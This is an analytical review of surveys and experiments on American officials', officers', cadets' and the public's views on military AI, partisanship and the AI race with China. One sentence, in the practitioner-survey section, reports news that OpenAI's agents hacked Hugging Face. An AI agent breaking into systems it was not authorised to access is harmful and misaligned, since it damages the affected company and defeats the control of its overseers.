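Expectations of war differed very little by party. The table shows how far the average Republican answer was above or below the average Democratic one in 2022, with other characteristics held constant. Answers ran from −2 to 2, and a negative number means Republicans expected less of an increase or were less favourable to the policy. The figures come from the full regression results in the preprint by Hatz and colleagues, who coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2. Each figure is therefore twice the published coefficient.

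| Question | Republican minus Democratic answer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI will raise the probability of great-power war | −0.02 | −0.21 to 0.16 |
| AI will raise the number of conflicts worldwide | 0.06 | −0.13 to 0.25 |
| Government should regulate AI | −0.73 | −0.95 to −0.50 |
| Rules to keep AI systems safe, robust and fair | −0.61 | −0.89 to −0.34 |
| Immigration reform for AI developers | −0.63 | −0.96 to −0.30 |
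| Subsidies for chips and AI hardware | −0.52 | −0.84 to −0.20 |

The confidence interval for great-power war includes a party difference of about a fifth of a point, but excludes one as large as the party differences over policy. Each step up a seven-step education scale, such as from a college degree to some graduate study, lowered the increase in the risk of war that officials expected by 0.07 points, about three times the estimated difference between the parties.

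Hatz and colleagues also used a stricter standard for statistical significance than Horowitz and Kahn. Because they ran many tests, they adjusted their p-values to limit the share of false positives among their significant results, then applied a threshold of 0.05. All four policy differences in the table met that threshold.

These answers are some evidence against the idea that Republicans played down the dangers of AI because they disliked regulation. If they had, they should have been less worried than Democrats about war, but they were about equally worried. They were also less hopeful than Democrats about AI's effects on physical health and quality of life. The parties seem to have disagreed more about what government should do than about what AI would do. The survey did not cover beliefs about China, so the same may not be true of those.

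The party gap over regulation also narrowed, from 32 points in 2022 to 16 in 2023, although the narrowing was not statistically significant. The share of officials who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. In the same period, according to the preprint, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. Expectations of great-power war did not change significantly.

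### Republicans and chip subsidies

Republican local officials were significantly less favourable than Democrats to subsidies for American chips and AI hardware, and to making it easier for foreign AI developers to immigrate. Both policies are obvious ways to compete with China, so Republican officials were not always more supportive than Democrats of measures that could help the United States win an AI race.

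This does not show that Republicans cared less about competition. They were less favourable to 13 of the 15 policies in the survey, including higher corporate taxes, wage subsidies and a universal basic income. Many probably disliked subsidies and immigration for reasons unrelated to AI, and could oppose such policies while still believing that the country must beat China.

Party cues may also have contributed. President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chip factories, in August 2022, between the survey's two waves. Republicans were already less supportive of chip subsidies than Democrats before he signed it, although he had been promoting the bill for months. The gap was slightly wider in 2023, at 0.63 points, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

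The chip result suggests that party positions on spending and immigration can outweigh any common interest in competing with China. Military AI may be different because many Republicans favour defence spending. None of the 15 policies concerned the armed forces, so Hatz and colleagues' data cannot show whether it is.

The result is also less precise than it would be if all 1,028 officials had rated chip subsidies. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers showed each official only five of the 15 policies, chosen at random, so only about a third rated this one. The researchers used a statistical method to fill in the missing answers from each official's other responses. They repeated this 120 times so that their results would reflect the uncertainty it added.

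### From local officials to national ones

Local officials make rules for some civilian uses of AI, and Hatz and colleagues point out that guidelines adopted in Seattle influenced Washington state law. But local officials have no say over how the Pentagon tests weapons.

In the combined sample, 54 percent of officials did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Their answers about war and military force were probably first reactions. A senator who has had years of classified briefings may have more settled views, and senators in either party could have moved away from the views of their party's local officials.

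Support in principle can also overstate how much officials trust a technology. Horowitz and Kahn asked the officials whether they supported the development of self-driving cars and whether they would ride in one. Support exceeded willingness to ride for 39 percent, and the reverse was true for only 10 percent. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that these officials may have overstated their support or, as regulators, kept an open mind about a technology they did not yet trust. Few local officials will ever have to rely on an AI weapon, so their support for military AI can rarely be checked against their willingness to use it.

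Local officials have no defence budgets to protect, so budget interests are unlikely to explain the party gap in their views on military force.

Local economic interests could still affect support for military AI, as they seem to have done with self-driving cars. Officials in the ten states with the most car manufacturing were less supportive of those cars, perhaps because they feared for local jobs. Hospital employment had no comparable effect on support for autonomous surgery. Horowitz and Kahn did not include defence employment in their models of the military uses, so they could not tell whether officials near a base or a weapons factory felt differently about military AI.

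Both surveys are also old for this subject. Horowitz and Kahn collected their answers more than two years before most people had used a chatbot, and Hatz and colleagues finished in June 2023. Local officials may since have followed their parties' national leaders, who now differ over limits on military AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* summarises a later survey by the International City/County Management Association, which received 635 responses in April and May 2024. But that survey was about AI in local services, and most respondents were appointed chief administrators or their deputies.

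A smaller worry is that Hatz and colleagues' respondents came from somewhat larger and more Democratic places than the average local official. In the counties whose officials responded in 2022, Biden's median share of the 2020 vote was 36 percent, compared with 30 percent across all counties. The researchers corrected for this in their regressions but not in the simple percentages, such as the 56 percent who expected a higher risk of war.

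Hatz and colleagues' survey included a small experiment. They asked a random group of officials to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in 2100. They then asked all the officials whether AI would be good or bad for the country up to that year. Officials who received the prompt gave answers that were 0.12 points more positive on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. A researcher could use the same design to test the race belief by replacing the prompt with news of a Chinese military AI programme and asking about American military AI. If answers varied about as much as in the original experiment, a sample of 1,000 local officials would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.22 points.

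Doing the same with Congress would be much harder because it has only 535 members. Even if a fifth of them answered, and those who did were evenly split between the parties and typical of their colleagues, an estimate of the party gap in support for a weapon could be off by about 17 percentage points in either direction. Sampling error alone could hide a partisan gap as large as the one Hatz and colleagues found over AI regulation in 2023.

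## Studies of national security practitioners and military officers

Researchers have also studied national security practitioners and military officers, who are closer to decisions about military AI than county and township officials are. In 2026, 111 practitioners, most of them current or former federal officials, answered a long American survey about AI. In 2023, nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include future generals and admirals, took part in an experiment on AI-enabled military technology.

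The studies deal with three distinct attitudes: trusting a system to work as intended, being willing to rely on it in a particular situation, and supporting its development by one's own country. An officer who distrusts an AI-guided drone might still use it if she has no other way to protect her troops, and she might support building it because China has one. Another officer might trust the same drone but oppose it on moral grounds. The belief that an AI race must be won bears most directly on support for development, because a rival's progress can be a reason to build a weapon but does not make the weapon more reliable.

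### Who answered the practitioner survey

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, reported the practitioner survey, which the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. They recruited people through professional networks and participants' referrals. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys. Of the respondents, 87 percent had served in the US government or still did, for a median of ten years. Among those with government experience, 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President. Only 17 percent, or about 16 people, had worked in or for Congress, including as staff.

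The survey reached some people who had held senior posts, such as former under secretaries and retired generals. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not report the answers of serving and former officials separately. Mauro (2026) writes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Bridget Williams, one of the researchers, said at the launch that many respondents were currently serving, but she gave no number. The two groups could easily differ, because a serving official may have seen newer intelligence about China and may feel some loyalty to current policy, while a former official may have left because she disagreed with it.

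Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used a questionnaire with more than 70 questions. The background questions they describe covered expertise, government service and experience with AI, and they list no measure of party, hawkishness or the belief that an "AI race" must be won. They mostly reported percentages and medians, without formal statistical tests. Their results therefore show what a group of experienced practitioners thought, but not whether those views were related to political outlook.

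The group was also unusually interested in AI. More than 93 percent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent worked on AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who regard AI as an important policy issue are probably overrepresented. A typical Pentagon budget official might worry less about AI or never have thought about it.

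The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, funded the survey. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree on a safe way to do it. Respondents answered in confidence, and the think tank says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. But the funder's concerns may have influenced which risks the questionnaire covered, and people who already worried about AI risk may have been more likely to take part.

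### How much risk AI leadership is worth

One question was close to the trade-off at the centre of the belief that an AI race must be won. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues paraphrase it, the question was what chance of catastrophe would be tolerable for society in exchange for "the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership". Thirty-five percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent. Another 26 percent would accept a risk of 5 percent or more, including 12 percent who would accept at least 20 percent. About a quarter said they were too uncertain to name a figure.

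Respondents also estimated the probability that before 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people. Twenty-six percent put it at 10 percent or higher. The researchers compared each person's estimate with the highest risk that person would accept. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. The percentages imply that 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine in the same range, and 22 in a lower one.

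The first two groups combined make up the survey's best-known result, the 61 percent who put the risk "at or above" what they would accept. These groups contain 34 people, fewer than a third of all respondents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, gives the 61 percent but omits that about half of the respondents dropped out of the comparison. Even if the 56 who remained had been a random sample of practitioners, the margin of error would have been about plus or minus 13 points.

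Whether a majority thought the risk was too high depends on how the nine people in the middle understood the question. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the chosen range in one place as the most risk that society should accept. On that reading, the nine thought the risk was tolerable, and only 45 percent thought it was too high. But the caption of their chart describes the range as a level of risk at which it would be "unacceptable to pursue AI leadership", which would mean that all 34 thought the risk was too high.

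A respondent whose estimate of the risk is above the limit she would accept may still want the United States to stay in the race. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and would accept no more than 5 percent, but thinks the chance would still be 9 percent if the United States stopped and China carried on. Pursuing leadership would then add only one percentage point of risk, and she could reasonably favour it. Another respondent who also answered 10 and 5 percent might think that the race itself causes most of the danger, and so want both countries to slow down. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to ask how much American restraint would reduce the risk.

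The estimates may also be out of date. The survey closed just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead researcher, said in the press release that she was sure such incidents would have influenced the results.

### Speed, safety and testing

When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 38 percent chose a balanced approach, 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. The report's foreword describes this as a tilt towards caution, but the three-point gap between safety and speed amounts to about three of the 111 respondents. The gap was wider for strong preferences, with 12 percent strongly favouring safety and only 2 percent strongly favouring speed. The question covered AI development in general, so respondents who chose speed may have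 been thinking of medicine or business as much as weapons.

Respondents had more confidence in testing and evaluation than in any other way of reducing catastrophic risk, and the least confidence in international coordination. On a five-point scale, 74 percent gave testing and evaluation one of the top two scores (a summary elsewhere in the report says 79 percent). Hegseth, by contrast, has listed testing among the barriers to military AI.

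Many of the same people probably thought the government was too slow. Fifty-nine percent named response speed as one of the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, and about a quarter of the written comments on obstacles to military AI were about slow purchasing. One respondent complained of "a culture that confuses caution with control". Others said progress depended on training staff, sharing data between incompatible systems and having leaders who tolerate some failed experiments.

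None of these complaints amounts to the speed claim, because the Pentagon could sign contracts faster or connect its databases without skipping any tests. One respondent warned that removing oversight by military lawyers and inspectors general could be "deeply catastrophic". Another thought that leaders had focused too much on risk and so held back innovation. The survey would have been more informative about military AI if it had asked whether respondents would waive a particular test, such as a trial of a drone's ability to tell soldiers from civilians, to field the drone a year earlier.

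### Limits on military AI

Only 2 percent of respondents saw no significant opportunity for AI to make the US military more effective. The opportunities they chose most often were cyber defence (73 percent) and intelligence analysis (61 percent). Their greatest concern about military AI, which 62 percent ranked in their top three, was that it would speed up decisions beyond commanders' ability to control them. This was followed by weapons that kill without human authorization, and then by the possibility that an adversary's AI would erode American technological superiority.

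That third concern is the closest the survey comes to the belief that an AI race must be won. It ranked below two fears about losing human control, but a ranking does not measure how strongly respondents felt, and someone who put it third may still have thought it very serious. Comparing respondents who ranked it highly with those who did not would be more useful. If the first group were more willing to accept autonomous weapons, that would at least be consistent with the idea that fear of falling behind increases support. The think tank has invited other researchers to analyse the data, so someone could still make this comparison.

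Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked which "red lines", or absolute limits, respondents would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed limit | Respondents who would propose it |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command systems autonomously | 89% |
| AI must not start military action that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
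| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of military operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorization | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Slotkin's bill would limit nuclear launches, autonomous killing and the surveillance of Americans, and a majority of these practitioners proposed similar limits in each case. But only 56 percent proposed a limit on autonomous killing, 40 points fewer than proposed human control of nuclear weapons. Some of the other 44 percent may approve of autonomous weapons. Others may think defensive guns should be allowed to shoot down missiles automatically, or may doubt that an absolute ban is the right way to control autonomous weapons.

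Support for speed and support for limits overlapped. At most 4 percent of respondents left out the nuclear limit, while 29 percent favoured speed in AI development. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 25 percent wanted both speed and the nuclear limit. Like Slotkin, these respondents wanted to move quickly, or at least to win, but also wanted a rule about what AI must never do.

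The near-unanimity also restricts how large any partisan gap over nuclear weapons could be, but the maximum depends on how many Republicans and Democrats took part. If the sample was evenly divided between them, the gap could be at most 8 points, even if everyone who left out the nuclear limit belonged to the same party. If only a tenth were Republicans, it could be as large as 40 points. On autonomous killing, the gap in an evenly divided sample could be as large as 88 points. The survey therefore gives some reason to expect the parties to agree on nuclear launches, but almost no information about whether they agree on autonomous weapons.

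### China and nuclear command

Fifty-four percent of the practitioners expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent expected it to reduce that risk. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10 percent were opposed and 17 percent were unsure. Most of the rest gave conditional support, often because they doubted that anyone could enforce one.

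These answers fit an official who sees the situation as a game of Chicken and therefore favours restraint. But the published figures do not show how many respondents both feared escalation and wanted agreements, only that at least 15 percent must have. Some supporters of arms control may only have hoped to limit China's weapons while the United States was ahead.

In their written answers, respondents openly disagreed about whether to compete. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, most of those who discussed the opportunity AI presents wanted to prevent a conflict, and one wrote that this was "orders of magnitude cheaper than fighting one". A vocal minority thought the opportunity lay in American primacy. The researchers say that opinion on this point split by professional background, as the office explanation would predict, but they do not give the numbers for each profession. Diplomats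 may favour agreements because agreements are their work, or they may have entered diplomacy because they already favoured agreements.

Among diplomatic and geopolitical risks, respondents were most concerned about the lack of international norms for military AI, which more than a third called extremely concerning. Nobody gave any other risk on the list that rating, which is so odd in a survey of this size that it may be due to a mistake in the scale or the coding. The 61 percent support for arms control is better evidence that respondents want international rules.

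Forty-two respondents, mostly specialists in defence or weapons of mass destruction, chose to answer more questions about nuclear weapons. Half thought the risks outweighed the benefits of putting current or near-term AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that leaders use to detect an attack and order nuclear strikes. Twenty-one percent viewed the idea positively, and the rest were neutral or had mixed views.

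The specialists worried more about mistakes than about sabotage. Sixty-two percent put faulty or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three risks, and the same share included automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine too readily. Several described an AI system misreading data during a crisis and leading a government into an unintended nuclear war. One worried that a weaker state might build an automatic retaliation system that malfunctioned.

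Seventy-two percent of respondents were also at least moderately concerned that competition over AI in nuclear command would intensify an arms race. The same percentage supported confidence-building measures, such as telling other countries how AI fits into one's nuclear systems, and 62 percent supported bans on specific uses. Only 42 people volunteered to answer these questions, so a change in four or five people's answers would move any of these figures by about ten points.

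### Officers' trust in AI

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reported a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an option to estimate the effect of each. In October 2023, he asked officers at the two war colleges to imagine the US Army adopting a new AI technology in a large war against an opponent of similar strength. Each officer rated nine versions of the scenario on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust.

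The versions differed in nine features. For example, one might describe a ground system that carries out strikes without human control or regulation, and another an aircraft that collects intelligence under international rules, with a human sharing control. The table shows how eight of the features affected trust, with Lushenko's scale converted to 0 to 100.

| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
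|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level instead of 0–2 | −31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +11 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +9 |
| Autonomy | Full instead of shared control | −9 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +7 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +5 |
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
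| Other country using the technology | China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia | No clear effect |

The ninth feature was how many American soldiers the technology saved, and officers trusted it less when it saved very few. One officer would accept civilian deaths only if the technology saved at least as many soldiers.

The officers trusted systems with shared control more than either fully autonomous or manually operated ones, and they did not want to remove AI from the battlefield. They trusted fully autonomous systems even less when those systems were used for strikes. Local officials and the public in the nine-country poll were similarly wary of lethal uses.

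Lushenko emphasises international oversight, but his figures suggest that officers cared more about having rules than about who wrote them. Average trust was 67 under international regulation and 66 under American regulation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Having no rules reduced trust about as much as full autonomy did. This is a practical objection to the speed claim, because an official who drops oversight to field a system sooner may end up with one that officers are reluctant to rely on.

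Given the large effect of civilian deaths on the ratings, some of what the experiment records as trust may be moral approval, which is closer to support. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But a bomber could perform exactly as expected and still kill hundreds of civilians, and an officer who gives it a lower rating for that reason is probably objecting to the deaths rather than predicting a malfunction.

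The officers also judged a battlefield technology, although Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war. He argues that officers probably use similar standards at every level, and suggests that researchers who doubt this could write scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Until someone does, it is safer to apply his results to weapons and surveillance systems than to software that advises a president.

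His sample was small. In *Trust but verify*, an earlier Modern War Institute account of the same experiment, he reported nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings, and cautioned that the officers were not representative of the US military, the Army or the Navy. Because each officer rated several versions, he could estimate the effects of precision or regulation fairly well, but comparisons between officers were still limited by the small sample.

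Lushenko asked officers about their political ideology after the scenarios and included it among the additional variables in his analysis. The only further finding he reports from those variables is that officers who favoured congressional approval for the military's use of AI trusted the technology more, by about 14 points. Even that result was significant only at the lenient 0.10 level, which Horowitz and Kahn also used. Ideology evidently had no striking effect, but the study could easily have missed a modest link between ideology and trust, because a sample of 100 officers gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.28 or stronger.

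The finding about Congress is also a correlation. Lushenko suggests that approval from political leaders might protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong, which would give officers a professional reason to want it. It is equally possible that officers who trust institutions in general tend to trust both Congress and the Army's new technology.

### When China has the technology too

The study varied which other country was using the technology, and this looks like a direct test of the race belief. Lushenko predicted that officers would trust AI more when an adversary was also using it, partly because many analysts describe an AI arms race among the great powers. Almost all the officers identified China and Russia as adversaries, but their trust was about 65 out of 100 whichever country was using the technology.

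This result is weak evidence about whether a race makes officers want more military AI. Every version of the scenario named another country that had the technology and put the United States at war with a powerful opponent. The study therefore compared officers who read about China with officers who read about France or Saudi Arabia, but never with officers who believed that only the United States had the technology. A version in which no other country had it would have been a better test.

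Trust was also a poor measure of support for military AI. If China adopts a technology, an American version may become more necessary but also less dependable. One officer pointed out that China might have developed ways to counter a system that it used itself. An officer could therefore trust the American system less and, for the same reason, support spending more on a better one.

The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest effect, since 800 ratings divided among six countries leave only about 130 for each. Lushenko's result is still evidence against a strong version of the race argument, in which merely mentioning a Chinese system makes officers set aside their doubts. According to Modern War Institute, a lack of oversight reduced trust even when officers read that China or Russia was adopting the technology.

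A researcher could test whether the rival affects support by keeping the same scenarios and also asking officers whether the United States should build the system. If officers reported low trust in the system but still said yes, that would suggest they supported it because of competition rather than confidence in the technology.

### From trust to use

Willingness to use a system depends on what is at stake. The Modern War Institute describes earlier work by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, which found that troops who coordinate air support for ground forces preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Many of these troops would presumably have accepted a drone for a less dangerous task, so asking only whether they trusted drones would not have revealed the difference.

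A survey also leaves out much of what makes wartime decisions difficult. Lushenko acknowledges that his experiment did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a crisis. Wargames can come a little closer, because experts play commanders or political leaders in an imaginary conflict and researchers can watch whether they use an AI system instead of asking whether they would.

A wargame could also test the effect of political outlook if the organisers recorded each player's party, hawkishness and view of the AI race before play began. They could then tell some randomly chosen teams that the rival's AI programme had stalled, and see whether players who had believed in the race changed their use of autonomous weapons the most. The main obstacle is the number of experts needed. Members of a team influence one another, so 100 experts in teams of five provide closer to 20 independent results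 than 100.

### Cadets, officers and civilians

In November 2023, Lushenko repeated his experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. According to Modern War Institute, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less precise systems, which misidentify more targets, particularly if those systems contributed a lot to the mission.

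Cadets and senior officers differ in age, rank and experience of war, so the comparison cannot show which of these explains the gap. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow examined the common assumption among researchers that junior personnel will simply trust AI. Other researchers have since summarised this work as showing that cadets trust AI in principle but take a conservative view of how the military should use and oversee it.

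That summary comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025, the three researchers gave an aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education. Two of the researchers also wrote the study of local officials' support for nine uses of AI.

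Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was right and whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training. Participants had to decide whether to act on the advice, so the experiment came closer to measuring use than trust.

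Cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often than civilians did. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser had been extensively tested, while testing made almost no difference to civilians. Neither group treated AI very differently from a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and that their trust more closely matched the adviser's reliability.

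Part of the difference probably comes from skill. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are usually right have less reason to take advice than people who are guessing, and a simple comparison of how often each group changed its answers does not account for this. The cadets were also more likely to be men and to study science or engineering, and they took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training made the difference.

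The cadets had mixed opinions of AI. They were more likely than the civilians to say that it had many beneficial applications and less likely to call it sinister, but they were also more worried about its dangers and much more sceptical of its accuracy. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points.

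Scepticism about a system can also be dangerous. As Kahn and colleagues recount, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Commanders need to know when to trust a system, so the cadets' attention to testing is a good sign. It also suggests that people with military training may respond to evidence about a weapon's reliability that would not change many civilians' minds, so a poll of the public could be a poor guide to officers' views of the same weapon.

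## Polls and experiments with the public

Pollsters have asked ordinary Americans whether they would support an AI weapon if other countries were building it, and whether they would support it otherwise. The surveys of local officials, practitioners and officers did not include this question. Some researchers have also told randomly chosen people that other countries already have such programmes, to see whether this changes their answers. These are the most direct tests so far of whether belief in a race makes people want more military AI, although ordinary Americans do not decide which weapons the Pentagon buys.

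### Support when other countries build first

Gallup, in partnership with the non-profit Special Competitive Studies Project, surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Vigers and Lall reported in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 percent supported and 48 percent opposed American development of "AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in military conflicts with other countries". When Gallup added the condition that other nations develop the weapons first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent.

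Most of the increase was in strong support, which rose by 13 points to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. The headline mentions China, but Gallup asked about other nations in general.

Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, found a similar shift in August 2018. They asked 2,000 adult internet users, "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" They then repeated the question, adding "if we know adversaries already are developing them".

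| | Brookings, 2018 | Gallup, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Support, no rival mentioned | 30% | 39% |
| Oppose, no rival mentioned | 39% | 48% |
| Support in the rival condition | 45% | 53% |
| Oppose in the rival condition | 25% | 32% |
| Net support | −9, then +20 | −9, then +21 |

The match in net support is partly a coincidence. Brookings asked about "AI technologies for warfare", which could include software that analyzes satellite images, while Gallup asked about autonomous weapons. About a third of Brookings respondents were unsure, compared with about an eighth of Gallup's. Still, mentioning a rival raised net support by about 30 points both before and after chatbots became common.

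In the rival condition, others are certain to build the weapons. At least 14 percent of Gallup's respondents must have switched to supporting the weapons when they considered this condition. Their answers fit the Stag Hunt, a game in which restraint is the better choice only while others are likely to hold back. The 32 percent who were still opposed may object on moral grounds, or they may think, as in the game of Chicken, that two armed sides are more dangerous than one. An official with either view would not change her mind on hearing that China was racing to build the weapons.

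Both pollsters asked the same people both questions, which is a weaker design than asking each person one question chosen at random. Someone who has just opposed a weapon can see that the second question offers a reason to reconsider, and may go along with it. Others may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. These reactions push the result in opposite directions, and the totals don't show which was more common.

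The first question also did not say that other countries were not building AI weapons. In the same Gallup survey, 87 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Many respondents probably had foreign AI weapons in mind before they read the second question. Believing that a rival is building these weapons, rather than believing that it is not, could therefore change support by more than 30 points.

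### Experiments that vary the message

Michael Horowitz, who later co-wrote the study of local officials' support for nine uses of AI, ran an early randomised experiment on public attitudes to autonomous weapons. The groups differed only in what they read. Support rose when Horowitz presented the weapons as more necessary, which he did in several ways. He described the result in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva.

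In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the same blog, Duck of Minerva, a critic objected that every version after the baseline favoured the weapons. A story about weapons that turned on their owners or slaughtered civilians would presumably have lowered support. The critic also thought that unprompted answers were the best guide to public opinion. But officials rarely think about a weapon without hearing someone argue for it, so it is useful to know how they respond to such arguments. The stronger objection is that a one-sided experiment cannot show whether an argument from necessity would still persuade people after someone had answered it.

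Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested messages on both sides. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles:

- A senior National Security Council official argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
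- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even at the cost of some American advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both.

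Only Musk's warning clearly changed people's answers, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. Hawking's warning described the same danger but had no clear effect. The difference between the two results may be due to chance.

The official's message did not raise support for investment, but this doesn't show that race talk has no effect. Even people who read no article had read about the arms race, and the statement itself mentioned falling behind China, so the official's message added little. As in Lushenko's experiment with officers, no group learned that there was no rival programme, so Zhang and Dafoe tested arguments about how to respond to a race, not the effect of believing in one. Their result for Musk's article does show that people who have just read about an arms race can still become less willing to join it.

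In *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel surveyed 2,500 Americans about lethal autonomous weapons and varied what they read about other countries' programmes. Respondents were more supportive of the weapons when they read that rivals or allies were already developing them. Because the researchers controlled who read this, respondents' existing hawkishness cannot explain the increase.

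They interpreted this as evidence that concern for security can override opposition to weapons that many people regard as taboo. The result for allies complicates that interpretation, because a British autonomous weapon poses little threat to Americans. News about allies might raise support for a different reason, such as making the weapons seem normal or showing that they work. A larger effect for rivals than for allies would be better evidence of a response to threat than the increase alone.

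DiGiuseppe and colleagues also compared people's existing views. Support for lethal AI weapons was highly correlated with perceived competition from other countries, but also with general support for AI, militarism and a favourable view of American dominance. A study of officials would probably find a similar correlation with perceived competition, and the survey's experiment helps interpret it. The experiment suggests that information about other countries accounts for some of that correlation, but the correlations with militarism and enthusiasm for AI mean that much of it could have other causes.

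Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. A University of Maryland survey also suggests that people can want a weapon if others have it and still prefer that nobody had it. In July and August 2025, the university's researchers briefed 1,202 adults on a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons and gave them arguments for and against it. One argument against the treaty was that restraint by the United States and its allies could give enemies an advantage, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

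Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74 to 81 percent found the arguments for it convincing. In the end, 74 percent favoured the treaty, down from 81 percent in 2024. The proposal included an international agency to enforce the ban, which may have reassured people who worried about cheating. If the Maryland and Gallup samples reflect the same public, at least 27 percent of Americans would support both building the weapons if others did and a treaty banning them for everyone.

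*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a cross-national study, points out that most experiments on autonomous weapons have used American respondents. It also criticises earlier experiments for often describing strikes on "terrorist" targets, which may have made people more willing to approve. The second problem matters more for a question about American officials. One who favours autonomous weapons against a small armed group might not want them in a war with China, which could retaliate.

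### How much people would give up to lead

In spring 2025, RAND, a research institute, asked 2,000 Americans to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. Seventy-two percent answered 6 or higher, and 37 percent answered 10. The answers were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned respondents would be if China became the leader. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) calls these results a "resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans see AI as a competition the country must win.

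RAND also examined whether people's views on AI leadership reflected their attitudes toward China or toward the technology. People more familiar with AI applications valued American leadership more, even after the researchers controlled for sex, education and age, but they were not clearly more concerned about Chinese leadership. RAND concluded that many Americans want their country to lead because they see opportunities in AI, while their concern about a Chinese lead comes from a broader view of China.

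That reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. A person can value AI's opportunities and also want to keep them from China, and familiarity with chatbots is a poor measure of either motive. A better test would be to ask some people how concerned they would be if China led in AI, and ask others the same question about Japan. If the answers were similar, concern about China in particular would explain little of the desire to lead.

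An official who wants American leadership for its economic benefits may be satisfied with better models and more data centres, while one who fears Chinese power has a more direct reason to want AI in the armed forces. RAND did not ask about military AI, so its data cannot show which group supports it more.

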